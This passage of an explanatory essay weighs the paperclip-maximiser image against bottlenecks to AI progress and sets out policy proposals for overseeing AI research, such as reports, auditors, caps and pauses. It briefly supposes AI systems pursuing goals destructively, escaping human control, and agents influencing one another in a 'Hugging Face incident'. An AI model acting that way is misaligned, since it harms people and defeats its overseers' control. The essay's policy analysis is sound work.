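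No prominent figure seems to have said explicitly that the paperclip scenario diverts effort from the real constraints on AI progress. US vice-president JD Vance came close at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that the future of AI would be won by building reliable power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). But he was criticising a general emphasis on safety and did not mention paperclips. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reproduces similar remarks by Huang, who said that pessimism was deterring investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

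Mollick comes closest on adoption. He says that most chief executives he talks to don't know what to do with AI, and he wants more attention to how companies can use it to help workers rather than replace them. Richards and colleagues discuss physical limits at length, but as bottlenecks to watch rather than remove. They treat fully automated mines, chip factories and power stations as "checkpoints" that would give warning before an AI could do without people.

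Fear of AI has probably not deprived the bottlenecks of money. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The shortages of memory and processors persist mainly because factories take years to build. Adoption is more likely to have been neglected, because it depends on managers' time and attention as well as money.

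Spending on bottlenecks also affects the danger. More chips for experiments would directly speed up AI self-improvement, and if they let companies automate AI research five years sooner, people would have five fewer years to learn how to control the result. Faster clinical trials, by contrast, would bring treatments to patients without doing much to speed up AI research.

Loosening some bottlenecks would even make people safer. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. More vaccine factories would remove a physical bottleneck and protect people against a disease released by an AI or by someone using one.

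### Measures that would help both sides

Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, propose three priorities for governments. Some of them are therefore asking governments to consider new obligations for their own employers. That fits poorly with the idea that such warnings serve only to weaken regulation, though large companies can usually afford new rules more easily than small ones.

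The first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments would consider requiring standard reports on how far compute, data, slow processes and tasks that are hard to automate hold back progress. The reports would also show how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They would cover how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how people oversee the systems. Some companies already publish such figures voluntarily. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But disclosure is uneven, and existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that developers use internally or don't specify what to measure.

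These reports would be useful whichever side is right. Figures on research compute could settle much of the dispute between METR and Tadepalli about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. Records of how long training runs and experiments take would help show whether generation times, which are crucial in Ord's model, are getting shorter. If progress slowed whenever research compute stopped growing, that would support the bottleneck view, and if it kept speeding up, governments would have an early warning.

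Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as auditors or supervisors. They compare this to how American regulators oversee nuclear power stations and banks.

The second priority is to develop ways to steer an intelligence explosion and limit its pace. Governments could require safety measures before a company expands automated research, cap how much AI ability may rise in a given period, or prepare to pause particular work in data centres. They could also subsidise safety research and treatments for neglected diseases, and negotiate international agreements that each side can verify. The two camps would disagree more here, because a cap deliberately creates a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that delay has drawbacks and that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing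 every company except a favourite.

The third priority is to prepare society for very fast change. It includes emergency plans for mass job losses and loss of control, safeguards on governments' own use of AI, and better defences against engineered diseases. This preparation would be worth doing even if no explosion came, and much of it would also address the concerns of Richards and colleagues, such as the effect on workers and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.

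### Does the paperclip image mislead?

The paperclip image can mislead people whether or not they take the danger seriously. It suggests a machine that could conquer the world but can't understand a simple request. In Bostrom's version the machine does understand but doesn't care, which a listener can easily miss. According to AI Frontiers, it is hard to imagine a current language model obsessively re-counting a pile of paperclips until it had consumed the world. Someone who took the story as a description of today's AI would have good reason to dismiss it.

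The factory version also suggests that the remedy is to word orders more carefully, but part of the problem in the Hugging Face incident came from training. Because the story has only one machine, it leaves out how the agents in that incident influenced one another.

The paperclip story also leaves out competition. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that even AI with fairly human goals could be dangerous, because humans with human goals fight over scarce resources. How such an AI treated people might depend on how it expected them to treat it. The commentary therefore proposes giving sufficiently capable AI some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from cooperation. This idea hardly applies to the paperclip story, because the machine there is already too powerful to need a bargain.

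Even so, the commentary keeps a modest version of the lesson, which is that if good behaviour doesn't follow automatically from ability, developers have to work on both. The story still works as an introduction to why a capable system might do damage without malice, because nobody would mistake making paperclips for a villain's ambition. But someone who wants to know what to inspect in a real AI company would learn more from the records of the Hugging Face agents.
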